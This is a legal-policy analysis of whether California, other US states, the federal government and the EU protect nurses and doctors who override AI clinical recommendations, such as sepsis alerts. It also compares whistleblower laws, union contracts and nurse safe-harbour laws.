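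The April version of AB 2575 treated each violation as unfair competition, with a civil penalty of up to $2,500, according to the Medical Board of California. The July amendments deleted that clause.

Other organisations also stopped opposing the bill. The behavioural sciences board's summer analysis lists 28 opponents, while the Senate's list of 13 August has nine, including the health records company Epic and the hospital group Scripps Health. That same summer, hospitals accepted a duty to leave room for clinicians' judgment but fought AB 2575, which would have limited their power to punish clinicians for using that judgment.

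### Who can enforce the duty

The July text would have let the state use its hospital and clinic licensing laws against a facility that broke the rules. A Senate analysis dated 14 August still describes such enforcement, but the final text, which is in a different code, doesn't provide for it.

It provides for two kinds of enforcement. The Medical Board or its osteopathic counterpart has jurisdiction over violations by physicians, which could matter to a doctor who runs a practice. If a violation amounts to practising a health profession without a licence, the relevant licensing board can seek a court order to stop it. This second remedy suits the ban on AI performing licensed functions but does little to enforce the duty to preserve judgment, because a hospital that presses its nurses to obey alerts is not obviously practising nursing without a licence.

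AB 1979 names no penalty for a hospital that fails to take reasonable steps, and it gives clinicians no express right to sue. It preserves any other remedies regulators have. California's general unfair competition law covers unlawful business practices, so the Attorney General might use it against a private hospital. But private plaintiffs can obtain only an injunction or the return of money under that law, not damages, according to a legislative analysis carried by CalMatters Digital Democracy. A nurse seeking to recover lost salary would therefore need a different legal claim.

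She could still argue that the dismissal itself broke the duty, since a nurse who will lose her job for disagreeing with the software hardly "retains the ability" to disagree. The argument has some force if the hospital routinely punishes overrides. It is weaker for a single dismissal, because the hospital could point to its policies and training and blame one manager. A court might also note that legislators passed a separate bill to ban retaliation in the same week, which suggests they did not think AB 1979 already banned it.

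### Which older laws protect an override

A hospital nurse's most obvious protection is section 1278.5 of the Health and Safety Code. It forbids a health facility to retaliate against an employee, a member of the medical staff or another health worker for presenting a grievance, complaint or report, or for taking part in an investigation into the quality of care. A nurse can complain to the hospital itself. If the hospital acts against her within 120 days of the complaint and the responsible staff knew of it, the law presumes retaliation unless the hospital rebuts that presumption. A nurse who wins can get her job and lost wages back.

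Section 1278.5 of California's Health and Safety Code covers doctors whom the hospital does not employ, and AB 2575 would not have. In *Fahlen v. Sutter Central Valley Hospitals* (2014), a physician lost his staff privileges and said the hospital had removed him for reporting poor nursing care. The California Supreme Court allowed him to sue under section 1278.5 without first getting a court to overturn the hospital's decision.

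But a nurse who reads an alert, decides it is false and moves on to her next patient has not presented a complaint to anyone. If she tells the charge nurse that the alert is wrong because the patient has leukaemia, she has a better case, although the hospital might call that an ordinary clinical disagreement. A written report that the software keeps giving false alerts for leukaemia patients would be much harder to dismiss.

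Section 1102.5 of the Labor Code covers employees in every industry, including University of California staff. It protects an employee who reports what she has reasonable cause to believe is a breach of the law to a government agency, or to someone at work who has authority over her or the power to fix the problem. An inaccurate alert is not in itself a breach of the law, so until now a nurse who reported one might have had trouble using this section. AB 1979 will help from January, because a nurse who reports that her hospital does not let staff depart from alerts will be reporting a suspected breach of section 22758.5. Clinicians may benefit more from being able to report breaches of this new duty than from direct enforcement of it.

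The same section also protects an employee who refuses to take part in an activity that would break the law. The employee does not have to complain, so this is the best statutory argument for a clinician who overrides an AI recommendation without raising a complaint. The difficulty is identifying a law that following the recommendation would have broken. In *Nejadian v. County of Los Angeles* (2019), a state appeal court held that the activity must actually be unlawful, and that an employee's reasonable belief that it is unlawful is not enough.

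Adam Hart worked in Nevada, so California law did not cover him. A California nurse who refused, as he did, to give fluids to a patient with a dialysis catheter could argue that giving them would have breached the state regulation that sets standards for competent nursing. If Beebe had refused to draw blood, her argument would have been weaker, because an unnecessary blood test is a small harm and the standards allow a nurse to protect her patient by trying to change a decision she disagrees with.

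Employees can take these claims to the Labor Commissioner as well as to court, so the Commissioner may already have to ask whether following an order would have broken a nursing regulation. That is the kind of clinical question the governor cited when he vetoed AB 2575.

Section 2056 of the Business and Professions Code, which is specific to physicians, forbids anyone to dismiss or penalise them for advocating medically appropriate care, whether they are employees or contractors. Advocacy means appealing against an insurer's refusal to pay, or protesting against a decision, policy or practice that the physician reasonably believes impairs her ability to give appropriate care. A doctor who objects to a rule that she must follow a sepsis score is clearly protesting against a policy, but one who orders a different treatment without raising an objection probably is not. The section also allows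 reasonable peer review, so a hospital could still examine whether a doctor's treatment was competent.

Finally, California courts let employees of private companies sue if their dismissal violates a fundamental public policy found in a statute or regulation. Courts have applied this rule to people dismissed for refusing to break the law and for carrying out a legal duty. A nurse could argue that she was dismissed for carrying out her duty to assess the patient herself, and that AB 1979 confirms how much the state values independent judgment. She would not need to have complained to anyone. Nobody can yet have tested a claim of this kind with AB 1979. Public employers are immune from these claims, so a nurse at a University of California hospital could not bring one.

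### Automated scores and other bills

Instead of dismissing a nurse for one override, a hospital might use software that records how often she acts on alerts, combines this with other measures and lowers her performance score each time she declines. SB 947, a 2026 bill on automated discipline and dismissal, dealt with the use of such scores. Rules of this type can require a person to review the evidence before the employer acts. That review would help a nurse if the software had counted a justified override as a failure and her manager was willing to correct it, but not if the manager decided the same overrides were a good reason to dismiss her. These rules would not help the nurse in our example, whose manager made the decision without any score.

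Two other bills from the session, as the Assembly Committee on Health describes them, would not have protected a clinician whose employer punished her for an override. SB 503, which was awaiting an Assembly vote in April, requires developers and deployers to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from patient care tools. The April version of SB 903, a psychotherapy bill that the governor vetoed, would have stopped licensed therapists from letting AI make independent therapeutic decisions.

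### What a union contract adds

A union contract may protect a nurse who silently overrides an AI recommendation better than any of these statutes does. Such contracts usually allow dismissal only for "just cause". Arbitrators typically ask whether the hospital's rule was reasonable, whether the nurse knew about it, whether the hospital investigated fairly and whether it treated other nurses the same way. The hospital has to justify the dismissal, and the nurse does not have to show that she complained or that obeying would have been illegal.

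University of California nurses have won a say in choosing AI tools, according to their union. This could keep a poor sepsis model out of the hospital, but it does not give nurses the right to override one. For a nurse already facing dismissal, the contract's articles on discipline and arbitration would matter more.

Unions also encourage nurses to put their concerns in writing. Many California nurses use a form called an "assignment despite objection" to record that they have accepted work they consider unsafe. A nurse could use a similar form to object to an alert protocol, and the form would serve as her complaint under section 1278.5.

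### What the dismissed nurse can claim

If the nurse who judged a sepsis alert to be false works at a private hospital and has no union contract, her legal protection depends largely on what she said, and to whom, before the hospital dismissed her.

| What she did | Her best claim | The main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored the alert and told nobody | Refusal to break the law (section 1102.5), or dismissal against public policy | She must identify a law that obedience would have broken, or persuade a court to accept an untested argument |
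| Told the charge nurse that the alert was wrong for this patient | Complaint about patient care (section 1278.5) | The hospital may call it a routine disagreement |
| Reported that staff were not free to override alerts | Complaint (section 1278.5) and report of a suspected breach of AB 1979 (section 1102.5) | The hospital may say it dismissed her for the override, not the report |
| Followed the alert, which was wrong | Probably none | These laws protect complaints and refusals, not reliance |

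The weakness in the third row is the most serious because it affects even a nurse who did everything she could to protect herself. Under section 1102.5, once she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the hospital must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway for a legitimate, independent reason. That standard is demanding, but an override can itself be such a reason because no statute expressly says that it cannot. A letter telling her that she was dismissed for overriding the software may therefore be the hospital's best defence under present law, whereas under AB 2575 it would have been close to an admission.

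For clinicians who override AI, the veto therefore left a gap only where the override was the employer's real and only reason for punishing them, they had not complained, and following the advice would have been lawful. A nurse in that position who has no union contract can bring only the untested public policy claim, and only if her employer is private. AB 2575 would have protected her. It would also have protected a nurse whose employer punished her solely for following the software, who now has almost no protection under California law.

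## How do other states, the US government and the EU protect the clinician's decision?

A nurse who silently overrides a sepsis alert and loses her job would have little protection in most other states either. The *Health AI Policy Tracker* (2026), by the legal and consulting firm Manatt Health, counts 33 health AI laws enacted in 22 states by the summer of 2026. The laws it describes mostly regulate chatbots, insurers and therapists, and none forbids employers from punishing clinicians for rejecting AI advice. A bill in the US Congress would forbid this nationwide. The EU has enacted rules on the power to override AI, but they do not yet apply to medical devices and do not address the clinician's job.

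### A federal right to override

The most detailed American proposal is the federal *Right to Override Act*, which Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced on 9 October 2025. It would bind anyone who employs health professionals or pays them for their work, including insurers. It would also bind a hospital where a doctor only has admitting privileges, so it would protect the independent surgeon whom California's AB 2575 left out. Its definition of decision support includes algorithms based on clinical guidelines, so it probably covers simple drug warnings as well as AI.

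The bill would require each organisation to have a policy that lets a professional override an output "in a timely manner" if she judges, within her scope of practice, that the override is right for the patient. The organisation could not punish her for doing so. Unlike AB 2575, the bill does not require the override to be the only reason for the punishment. For complaints to the Department of Labor, it uses the burdens of proof from an aviation whistleblower law. A nurse would have to show only that the override contributed to her punishment, and the hospital would then have to meet the same demanding standard of proof as under section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. The hospital therefore could not defeat her claim just by showing that there were some genuine complaints about her lateness.

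The bill does not list the standard of care among the conditions for this protection. If a hospital dismissed a nurse for failing to recognise sepsis, the main question would be whether she had used her judgment, not whether a careful nurse would have agreed with her. That would spare the Department of Labor many of the clinical questions that worried California's governor, but it would make it harder for a hospital to discipline a nurse who made an honest but dangerous mistake. The hospital's best defence might be that it disciplines every nurse who misses sepsis in this way, whether or not the software raised an alert.

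The bill defines punishment broadly to include dismissal, demotion, a poor performance review, a more burdensome work schedule, a retaliatory investigation and the loss of admitting privileges. It also restricts sharing data on how often a named clinician overrides the software, which would make it harder for managers to rank nurses by how closely they follow it. A hospital could still share the data with a patient to explain a decision, or in legal proceedings. But the bill has no express exception for peer review, so a manager might hesitate to tell a review committee that a nurse had rejected twenty correct alerts.

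Clinicians would get some of the information that an earlier version of AB 2575 required but that was dropped during the bill's passage. Their employer would have to train them on how the software was developed, its limitations and possible biases, and when an override is appropriate. A committee with at least as many non-managers as managers would meet every quarter to review the employer's policies.

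A clinician who suffered retaliation could complain to the Department of Labor or sue in federal court. The Department could fine the employer up to $76,987 per violation, or ten times that for repeat violations. A court could award her up to three times her losses, plus $5,000 to $20,000 for each override she was punished for, and could reinstate her while the case continued. An arbitration agreement with her employer would not stop her from suing. A state that accepted federal money for a programme would also give up its immunity from such suits by people who work in it. That could help a nurse at a University of California hospital, who cannot bring California's public policy claim.

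The bill expressly gives no protection against malpractice claims. It also does not protect a clinician whose employer punishes her for following the software, because it covers only decisions that go against the software's output.

National Nurses United endorsed the bill, according to Capitol Releases. LegiScan's *Right to Override Act* (2025) lists only one action, the bill's referral to the Senate health committee on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

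### What state bills offer nurses

The Illinois General Assembly's *HB4804* would give registered nurses the right to refuse to use AI "when patient safety requires refusal", and would forbid employers to retaliate for good-faith refusals. This wording fits a nurse who refuses to use a tool at all. A nurse who reads an alert and then rejects it would have to argue that she was also refusing to use the AI. That argument would be reasonable, because the same section directs nurses to decide whether to accept or reject each output.

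The ban on retaliation is also hard to enforce. The bill lets the state's licensing department fine a health care employer that neglects certain duties, such as training nurses in the software's known failures. But the ban is in a different section, which sets no penalty and gives nurses no express right to sue, so they might have to rely on Illinois's general employment law.

In return for this rather weak protection, she would take on new duties to review every output independently and document why she accepted or rejected it. On a ward with frequent alerts, that could mean dozens of entries in a shift. The department can already discipline nurses for material violations of the Nurse Practice Act, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, so repeated failures to document could put her licence at risk. The bill also adds specific grounds for discipline, such as using AI in place of a nurse's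 own assessment.

HB 4804 would help nurses by requiring employers to give them access to the inputs and key factors behind any recommendation used in direct patient care. Under such a rule, Melissa Beebe could have checked the basis for her patient's sepsis alert when it appeared. The House returned the bill to its Rules Committee on 27 March 2026, the date of a cancelled committee hearing, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for HB 4804* (2026).

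Pennsylvania's HB 1925 got further, passing the state House on 30 September 2026 and going to a Senate committee on 14 October, according to LegiScan's *PA HB1925*. The legislature's two-year session ended on 30 November, and bills that had not passed by then lapsed. PASNAP, a union of nurses and other health workers that supports the bill, says in *Artificial Intelligence in Pennsylvania Hospitals* that it would require facilities using AI to ensure that a qualified person still makes an individual assessment.

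PASNAP wants broader protection than it says the bill provides. It argues that clinicians should face neither discipline nor liability for rejecting AI advice, even if the advice was right, or for following advice that was wrong. That would combine an employment protection with a malpractice safe harbour. The union says AI is wrong about 20 percent of the time, citing "multiple studies" that it does not name. A single error rate is of little use for judging tools as different as a sepsis score and a note-writing program. PASNAP also wants to bar clinicians in their first two years of practice from using AI for assessment or diagnosis, because it thinks they are more likely to follow the AI uncritically.

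Oklahoma's HB 1915, a bill on AI devices in health care, has made no visible progress since its referral to the House Rules Committee in February 2025, the latest action listed in LegiList's *HB 1915* (2025).

### How a duty to review can expose the clinician

States have been more willing to require clinicians to check AI than to protect them when they disagree with it. Texas's SB 1188, which took effect in September 2025, lets practitioners use AI for diagnosis if they act within the scope of their licence, review the records the AI creates to the standard set by the Texas Medical Board, and tell patients that they use it. The law does not prohibit employers from punishing practitioners for rejecting the AI's suggestions.

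Suppose software drafts a note for a Texas doctor and leaves out a patient's chest pain. She signs the note without noticing, another doctor relies on it, and the patient has a heart attack. The patient's lawyer could call experts to say that a careful doctor would have read the note properly, even without SB 1188, but the law also lets the lawyer point to a written duty to review. Courts in many states treat the breach of a safety law as evidence of negligence, and sometimes as negligence in itself. A licensing board may also be able to act on a missed review even if no patient was hurt.

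A doctor may sign a note after a few seconds because her employer gave her forty notes to check before lunch. SB 1188 requires her to review the note but does not guarantee her time to do it. A hospital can therefore benefit from the software's speed while the clinician remains answerable for the software's mistakes.

A legal duty to review AI output may add little to what the standard of care already requires, since a careful doctor should read a note before signing it anyway. If she rejects a recommendation and records a good reason, that record could also be her best evidence later. The extra risk is greatest when the law requires a separate review or written explanation for every output, as the Illinois bill would, because a busy clinician will eventually miss one.

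Colorado and Maine similarly passed laws in 2026 that make therapists responsible for all AI-assisted interactions and outputs, according to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026). The same review describes a Texas rule that requires behaviour analysts to personally check all treatment materials made with AI and document the check in the client's file. Missouri's SB 1598 would have gone further by extending malpractice to negligent or excessive reliance on AI. Missouri's session had ended by the summer, and Manatt Health found that no state had passed a bill on liability for AI harm by then.

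Insurance laws in many states protect a clinician's decision from being overridden by an insurer's AI. The insurer may use AI to assess whether a treatment that a doctor has ordered is necessary, but it can't refuse payment based on the AI's assessment alone. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026) lists seven states that passed rules on insurers' AI in 2026: Alabama, Colorado, Georgia, Illinois, Iowa, Utah and Washington. Manatt Health also lists Minnesota. Pennsylvania's HB 1925 would similarly bar insurers' algorithms from overriding a provider's clinical judgment, according to Mondaq's *State legislatures consider oversight of artificial intelligence in health insurance decisions* (2026). A federal bill, the DNAI Act, has the same aim, according to *Landsman Introduces Bipartisan Legislation to Keep AI from Making Health Care Decisions*, published by Landsman's office.

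These rules help the doctor who ordered the treatment, but they often depend on another clinician, who reviews proposed denials for the insurer. If she keeps approving treatment that the software would refuse, her employer may decide that she is too generous. A law that only requires her review does not protect her job, but the Right to Override Act would, because it expressly covers professionals who make coverage decisions for health plans.

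### Federal rules that rely on an independent clinician

Federal civil rights law gives clinicians another reason to question a tool. A rule that the US health department adopted in 2024, 45 CFR 92.210, bars organisations that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". The term covers paper checklists and calculators as well as AI. Since May 2025 these organisations have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. A doctor who takes Medicaid patients in her own practice may have to comply herself.

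The rule would have mattered for the birth calculator that predicted lower success for Black and Latino women. A hospital could reduce the risk of discrimination by letting doctors depart from the calculator's estimate, and a doctor disciplined for departing from it could argue that the hospital had undermined its own efforts. But the rule gives her no general right to override a tool. It protects patients from discrimination, and an ordinary false alarm about sepsis would not breach it. Federal procedures for enforcing the rule forbid retaliation against people who complain of discrimination, so she would be safer if she complained, as under California law. On 30 September, according to Nonalgorithmic, California's governor signed SB 503, which places a duty similar to the rule's on developers and deployers.

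Device law depends even more on the clinician's independence. In 2016 Congress exempted some decision support software from regulation as a device. To qualify, the software must let the professional review the basis for its advice, and it must not analyze images or signals, such as scans or heart tracings. A tool that reads scans is therefore still a device, even if the radiologist can easily check its work. Sepsis alerts have also been hard to fit within the exemption. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA listed software that raises an alarm for sepsis as an example of a device, and treated urgency as a reason to doubt that a clinician could check the advice independently.

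Until January 2026, the FDA expected software exempt from device rules to offer more than one option. Under its new guidance, the agency does not intend to enforce those rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Developers therefore don't have to add pointless alternatives, but a clinician may see only one recommendation from a product that the FDA has not reviewed.

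The exemption depends on what the developer intends the software to do, and it does not govern a hospital's protocol for using it. A hospital could buy software that qualifies because nurses can check its reasoning, then order them to follow every recommendation. The FDA would not have reviewed the software, the nurses could not act on their own judgment, and device law would give them no claim against the hospital.

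A proposed federal rule could also reduce the information clinicians get about AI tools. Federally certified health records software must currently provide a "model card" for some of these tools, which describes how the developer built and tested them. The rule would remove this requirement. Manatt Health reported in July that the comment period had closed in February but the government had not issued a final rule.

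The assumption that a clinician reviews each recommendation no longer holds for every product. Manatt Health reports that in June 2026 the company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for a system that talks to patients between appointments and adjusts their medication within limits their clinician set in advance. The system is a regulated device, not exempt software. A right to override an individual dose is therefore useful only if the clinician learns of the dose in time.

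### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals with overrides directly. Article 14 requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the person overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, stop it safely, decide not to use it, and "disregard, override or reverse" its output. Most AI software that informs diagnosis or treatment will be high-risk, because EU device law requires an outside body to assess it.

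Article 14 also mentions by name automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. The developer must enable the person overseeing the system to remain aware of this tendency. A warning in the manual might help a developer show compliance, but a nurse can know that people trust software too readily and still not notice when she is doing it.

Article 26 requires deployers such as hospitals to use the system according to its instructions, monitor it, and keep the logs under their control for at least six months. They must tell workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system in the workplace. They must also assign oversight to people with the necessary "competence, training and authority", and support them. The authority requirement is the most useful to clinicians, because a hospital that assigns a nurse to oversee a sepsis system but dismisses her for rejecting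 an alert will struggle to argue that she had authority to reject it.

However, the hospital decides who oversees the system. It could assign oversight to a senior physician and tell bedside nurses to act on alerts unless the physician intervenes. A nurse in Beebe's position would then have no clear right under Article 14 or 26 to refuse the blood draw, even though the physician could override the system.

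A breach of either article could cost a company up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Smaller companies face lower limits, and each country decides to what extent it will fine public bodies, including public hospitals. The Act does not give a dismissed clinician a claim for damages, but it extends the EU's whistleblower protections to people who report breaches. Most EU countries also already require employers to justify a dismissal. A German or French nurse would therefore be better protected than an American nurse without a union contract.

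None of these rules yet applies to AI in medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but in 2026 the EU's legislators agreed to postpone that to 2 August 2028. Emergency patient triage systems are on a separate list of high-risk uses, for which the new date is 2 December 2027. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed moving medical devices into a part of the Act where Articles 14 and 26 would not apply directly. If that proposal becomes law, clinicians will instead depend on whatever oversight rules the EU writes into device law.

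| Rule and status | Who is bound | What it protects | Remedy | Main exceptions and limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right to Override Act (US bill, in committee) | Employers, insurers, and hospitals that grant privileges | Overrides the professional judges right for the patient | Fines, damages, reinstatement | No protection for reliance or against malpractice claims |
| Illinois HB 4804 (bill, returned to Rules Committee) | Nurses and their employers | Good-faith refusal to use AI | None stated for retaliation | Nurse must document each acceptance or rejection |
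| Texas SB 1188 (law) | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis | No act by the clinician | Penalties for breaching the duties | No ban on retaliation |
| State insurance laws (dates vary) | Insurers | Human review before AI denies care, in many states | Depends on the state | Usually protect the treatment decision, not the reviewer's job |
| 45 CFR 92.210 (rule adopted in 2024) | Recipients of federal health funding | Patients' freedom from discrimination; complaints about it | Federal enforcement, including loss of funding | No general right to override |
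| FDA exemption (law, with 2026 guidance) | Software developers | No act by the clinician | FDA can regulate software that fails the conditions | Does not govern hospital protocols |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (postponed for medical devices) | Developers and deployers | The overseer's ability to override | Fines; protection for people who report breaches | Hospital chooses the overseer |

### Could Washington cancel the states' protections?

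In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 to discourage states from regulating AI. He directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered too burdensome and the Commerce Department to list such laws by 11 March 2026. National Nurses United objected that the administration was trying to ban state rules while pushing technology that would take nurses away from their patients. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the administration has to persuade a court that the law is invalid or persuade Congress to override it.

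By July the Commerce Department had not published its list, according to Manatt Health. The Justice Department had joined one lawsuit, the AI company xAI's challenge to Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. A federal court halted enforcement of that law in April, and Colorado replaced it with a narrower one in May. The new law exempts most health organisations covered by the federal privacy law HIPAA, but not when they use automated systems for employment decisions, such as which nurses to dismiss.

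The lawsuit over Colorado's law has little bearing on protection for clinicians who override AI recommendations. The Justice Department argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making developers consider characteristics such as race and sex. A ban on punishing a nurse for rejecting an alert does not require anyone to consider those characteristics.

The leading proposals in Congress differ in scope. One is a draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June but had not formally introduced by July. It would block state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but it expressly exempts state laws on the use of AI and laws that apply to everyone. An employment protection like AB 2575's, or a duty on hospitals like AB 1979's, should survive, because both concern what an employer or hospital does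 with the software. A state rule on how developers train or test models would be at greater risk.

Senator Marsha Blackburn has released a separate draft that would override state AI laws and create a federal duty of care for developers. How much it would weaken state protections for clinicians depends on how Congress defined a state AI law. A ban on retaliation that mentions AI might fall within a broad definition, while an older law protecting anyone who complains about patient care probably would not. States could reduce the risk by writing the protection as an ordinary employment rule that covers a clinician's judgment whether she disagrees with software, a paper checklist or a manager. The Right to Override Act would avoid the conflict because it expressly leaves state laws and union contracts in place.

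## What did earlier safe harbours for nurses and doctors achieve?

Since 1997, nurses in Texas have been able to claim a safe harbour when an employer asks them to do something they believe would breach their duty to a patient. The rule is general and does not mention software. New Mexico adopted a shorter version in 2019, and as of 2021 no other state had one, according to the Texas Board of Nursing's *SHNPR Resource*. Doctors have had a different kind of safe harbour, which defends them against malpractice claims if they followed a clinical guideline. Neither kind has an impressive record. New Mexico nurses seldom used theirs in its first year, and a study of Oregon malpractice claims found that a guideline rule would have changed the result of about one claim in a hundred.

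### How a Texas nurse claims the protection

The rule is in section 303.005 of the Texas Occupations Code, *Request for Peer Review Committee Determination* (2025), and the state's nursing board sets out the procedure in its rule 217.20. A nurse must act in good faith, which means she needs a reasonable factual or legal basis for her request but doesn't have to be right. Section 303.005 applies to employers with at least eight nurses, and if the case concerns a registered nurse, at least four of them must be registered nurses.

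Suppose a Texas hospital's protocol requires a blood draw after every sepsis alert, and a charge nurse tells a colleague to draw blood from a patient with leukaemia. The colleague thinks the alert is false and the infection risk unjustified. The Texas Board of Nursing's *Frequently Asked Questions* describe most of what follows:

1. *She objects before acting.* She must tell her supervisor that she is invoking safe harbour before she draws the blood. She can also invoke it in the middle of a shift if her assignment changes, but never afterwards.
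2. *Somebody writes it down.* A short request gives her name, the time and place, who gave the instruction and why she objects. Since 2019 she has been able to make the request aloud if the patient can't wait. Her supervisor then writes the record, and both of them sign it.
3. *She completes a full account before going home.* It describes the conditions on the ward and explains how the blood draw would have breached her duty, if possible by citing a nursing standard.
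4. *Other nurses review the request.* Nurses must hold three-quarters of the seats on the hospital's peer review committee, and only registered nurses vote on a registered nurse's case. Nobody with power over her job may be a member, and the charge nurse may appear only as a witness.
5. *The chief nurse responds.* The committee has 14 days from the request to reach a finding. The chief nurse then has 48 hours to tell the nurse what it found and whether the chief nurse agrees, under the timetable in the Texas Board of Nursing's *BON Safe Harbor Resources for Facilities* (2020).

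The nurse may draw the blood while she waits. The nursing board can't discipline her for doing so until 48 hours after she learns the committee's finding, and her employer can never punish her for making the request. Texas law therefore protects a nurse who follows an alert under protest, while California law gives almost no protection to a nurse who follows bad advice.

Refusing is riskier because, although the hospital must consider the committee's finding before it disciplines a nurse for a refusal, the chief nurse may reject the finding in good faith. Section 301.352 separately protects a nurse who refuses because she believes in good faith that the act would break nursing rules, provided she gives that reason at the time. This test is easier to meet than the one in section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, which requires the act to actually be unlawful.

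In practice, the board's guidance encourages nurses to comply. It tells them to refuse crimes, unprofessional conduct and tasks they lack the basic skills for. In a staffing dispute, however, the board expects a nurse normally to accept the assignment, because her supervisor will usually have some reasonable basis for it. A hospital could likewise argue that a sepsis alert that works well for most patients is a reasonable basis for ordering a blood draw. The nurse would then record her objection but still draw the patient's blood.

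The medical staff or medical director makes the final decision in disputes about whether a doctor's order was medically reasonable. This could matter a great deal for AI because, where doctors have approved a sepsis protocol as a standing order, the same doctors might decide a nurse's objection to it.

Safe harbour has no effect on malpractice or criminal liability. It also doesn't cover what the nurse did before she invoked it, or unrelated mistakes on the same shift. The committee's proceedings are confidential and inadmissible in court, so a nurse cannot show a malpractice jury a finding in her favour.

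If a nurse's employer retaliates, she can complain to the agency that oversees it or sue for damages. But *Texas Patient Advocacy and Whistleblower Protections*, a chart from the Texas Nurses Association, notes that she can't sue a government employer under the safe harbour law. The chart calls the law "as much a conflict resolution law as it is a whistleblower law". That is fair, because a supervisor who hears the nurse's objection in time can change the assignment before anyone is harmed.

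### New Mexico's shorter version

New Mexico considered copying the Texas law and decided against it. The New Mexico Board of Nursing's *Report to the Legislative Health and Human Services Committee* (2018) gives the conclusions of a task force of nurses, hospitals, medical schools and a union. The task force thought the Texas law would be burdensome because it required detailed paperwork and relied on peer review committees that Texas employers already had to run. It still recommended a law because nurses were worried, although it had no figures on how common retaliation was.

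The resulting law, *Safe harbor; health care facility responsibility* (New Mexico Statutes, 2024), lets a nurse invoke safe harbour if she believes she lacks the skills to do an assignment safely, or if she questions the medical reasonableness of another health care provider's order that she has to carry out. A nurse who knows how to draw blood can't use the first ground. To use the second, she would have to argue that an instruction based on an alert is another provider's order. That should be easy if a doctor gave the instruction, and harder if the alert triggered the task directly.

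As in Texas, the nurse must invoke the protection before she acts, and the facility may not punish her or report her to the nursing board for making a request in good faith. The review afterwards is much less demanding than in Texas. It must include at least one other staff nurse and a nurse manager, and its purpose is to prevent similar situations. The law sets no deadline for the review and does not require the reviewers to decide whether the nurse was right.

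### Who uses these protections, and what happens to them

The Texas board tells nurses to send safe harbour requests to their employers and not to the board, so it cannot easily count how often nurses invoke the protection. In New Mexico, *The Safe Harbor For Nurses Survey, One Year Later* surveyed 463 nurses during the Covid-19 pandemic. Only 52 percent knew of the state's safe harbour law, and 25 percent said their employer had given them any orientation on it.

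About 21 percent of respondents said that they or a colleague had been in a situation where safe harbour seemed appropriate, but only 8 percent said that they or a colleague had invoked it. Most of the situations they described involved understaffing or work in an unfamiliar unit. A few involved clinical orders, such as an order for a dose of magnesium that a nurse thought was unsafe.

Some nurses did not use the law because they were afraid. "Are you kidding, we would lose our jobs," one wrote. Others met obstacles. A house supervisor laughed at one group of nurses, and the computer system for filing their request was down. Another hospital told nurses to invoke safe harbour before they heard the report on their patients, so they would have had to object to an assignment before knowing what was wrong with it.

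The survey asked the nurses who knew of an invocation, about 37 people or 8 percent of the sample, whether retaliation had followed. Six percent of them, which may be only two people, said yes, 31 percent said no and 63 percent didn't know. The nurses chose whether to take part, and two colleagues could have described the same event, so the survey can't give a reliable rate of retaliation. It is more worrying that only 20 percent said the review required by law had taken place.

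Even a successful objection might not protect the patient. One nurse invoked safe harbour and refused to give medications, and the chief nurse ordered a charge nurse to give them instead. Similarly, a hospital could choose not to punish a nurse who overrides an alert but assign the task to someone else.

Writing for New Mexico's nursing board in *Agency Bill Analysis*, Ferguson (2026) said the board knew of nurses who had suffered retaliation for invoking safe harbour, usually where nobody had followed up. The New Mexico Legislature's *House Bill 115* (2026) would have required questions about retaliation in each review and banned bullying. The House postponed the bill indefinitely in January 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Protections for Nurses Invoking Safe Harbor* (2026).

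The best-known Texas case concerned a report to a regulator, not a safe harbour request, but it shows how badly a ban on retaliation can fail before it works. In 2009 two nurses in Winkler County anonymously reported a doctor to the state medical board. According to a Texas training presentation appended to the New Mexico task force's report, the hospital dismissed them and prosecutors charged them with felonies. Prosecutors dropped one case, and a jury acquitted the other nurse after an hour. The county later paid the nurses $750,000, and the doctor, the sheriff, the county attorney and the hospital administrator were convicted of crimes.

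### Doctors who followed a guideline

The doctors' safe harbour protects doctors for following guidelines, not for objecting. In *The Value of Clinical Practice Guidelines as Malpractice "Safe Harbors"*, Bovbjerg and Berenson (2012) saw promise in it for reducing wasteful defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order mainly to avoid lawsuits. A doctor who knows that a guideline will protect her has less reason to order an unnecessary scan.

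Maine tried a safe harbour in the 1990s through a demonstration project in anaesthesiology, emergency medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, and radiology. A doctor who joined could defend a malpractice claim by showing that she had followed one of the project's guidelines, but the patient could not use the same guidelines against her. Doctors hardly ever raised the defence, and the project had no measurable effect on claims or insurance premiums. Maine is a small state with few malpractice trials, so even a useful rule might have had little visible effect.

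Researchers in Oregon instead asked how such a rule would have affected past claims. Kachalia, Little and colleagues (2014), in *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety*, analysed closed malpractice claims from 2002 to 2009. The rule would have changed the outcome in the doctor's favour in 1 percent of them, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor*, but Healthcare Dive gives the result as three of 970 claims, or about 0.3 percent.

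A low figure makes sense because the rule matters only if a guideline covered the patient's problem, the doctor followed it, and she would have lost or settled without the rule. A doctor who follows a sound guideline already has a good defence, because experts can testify that she met the standard of care.

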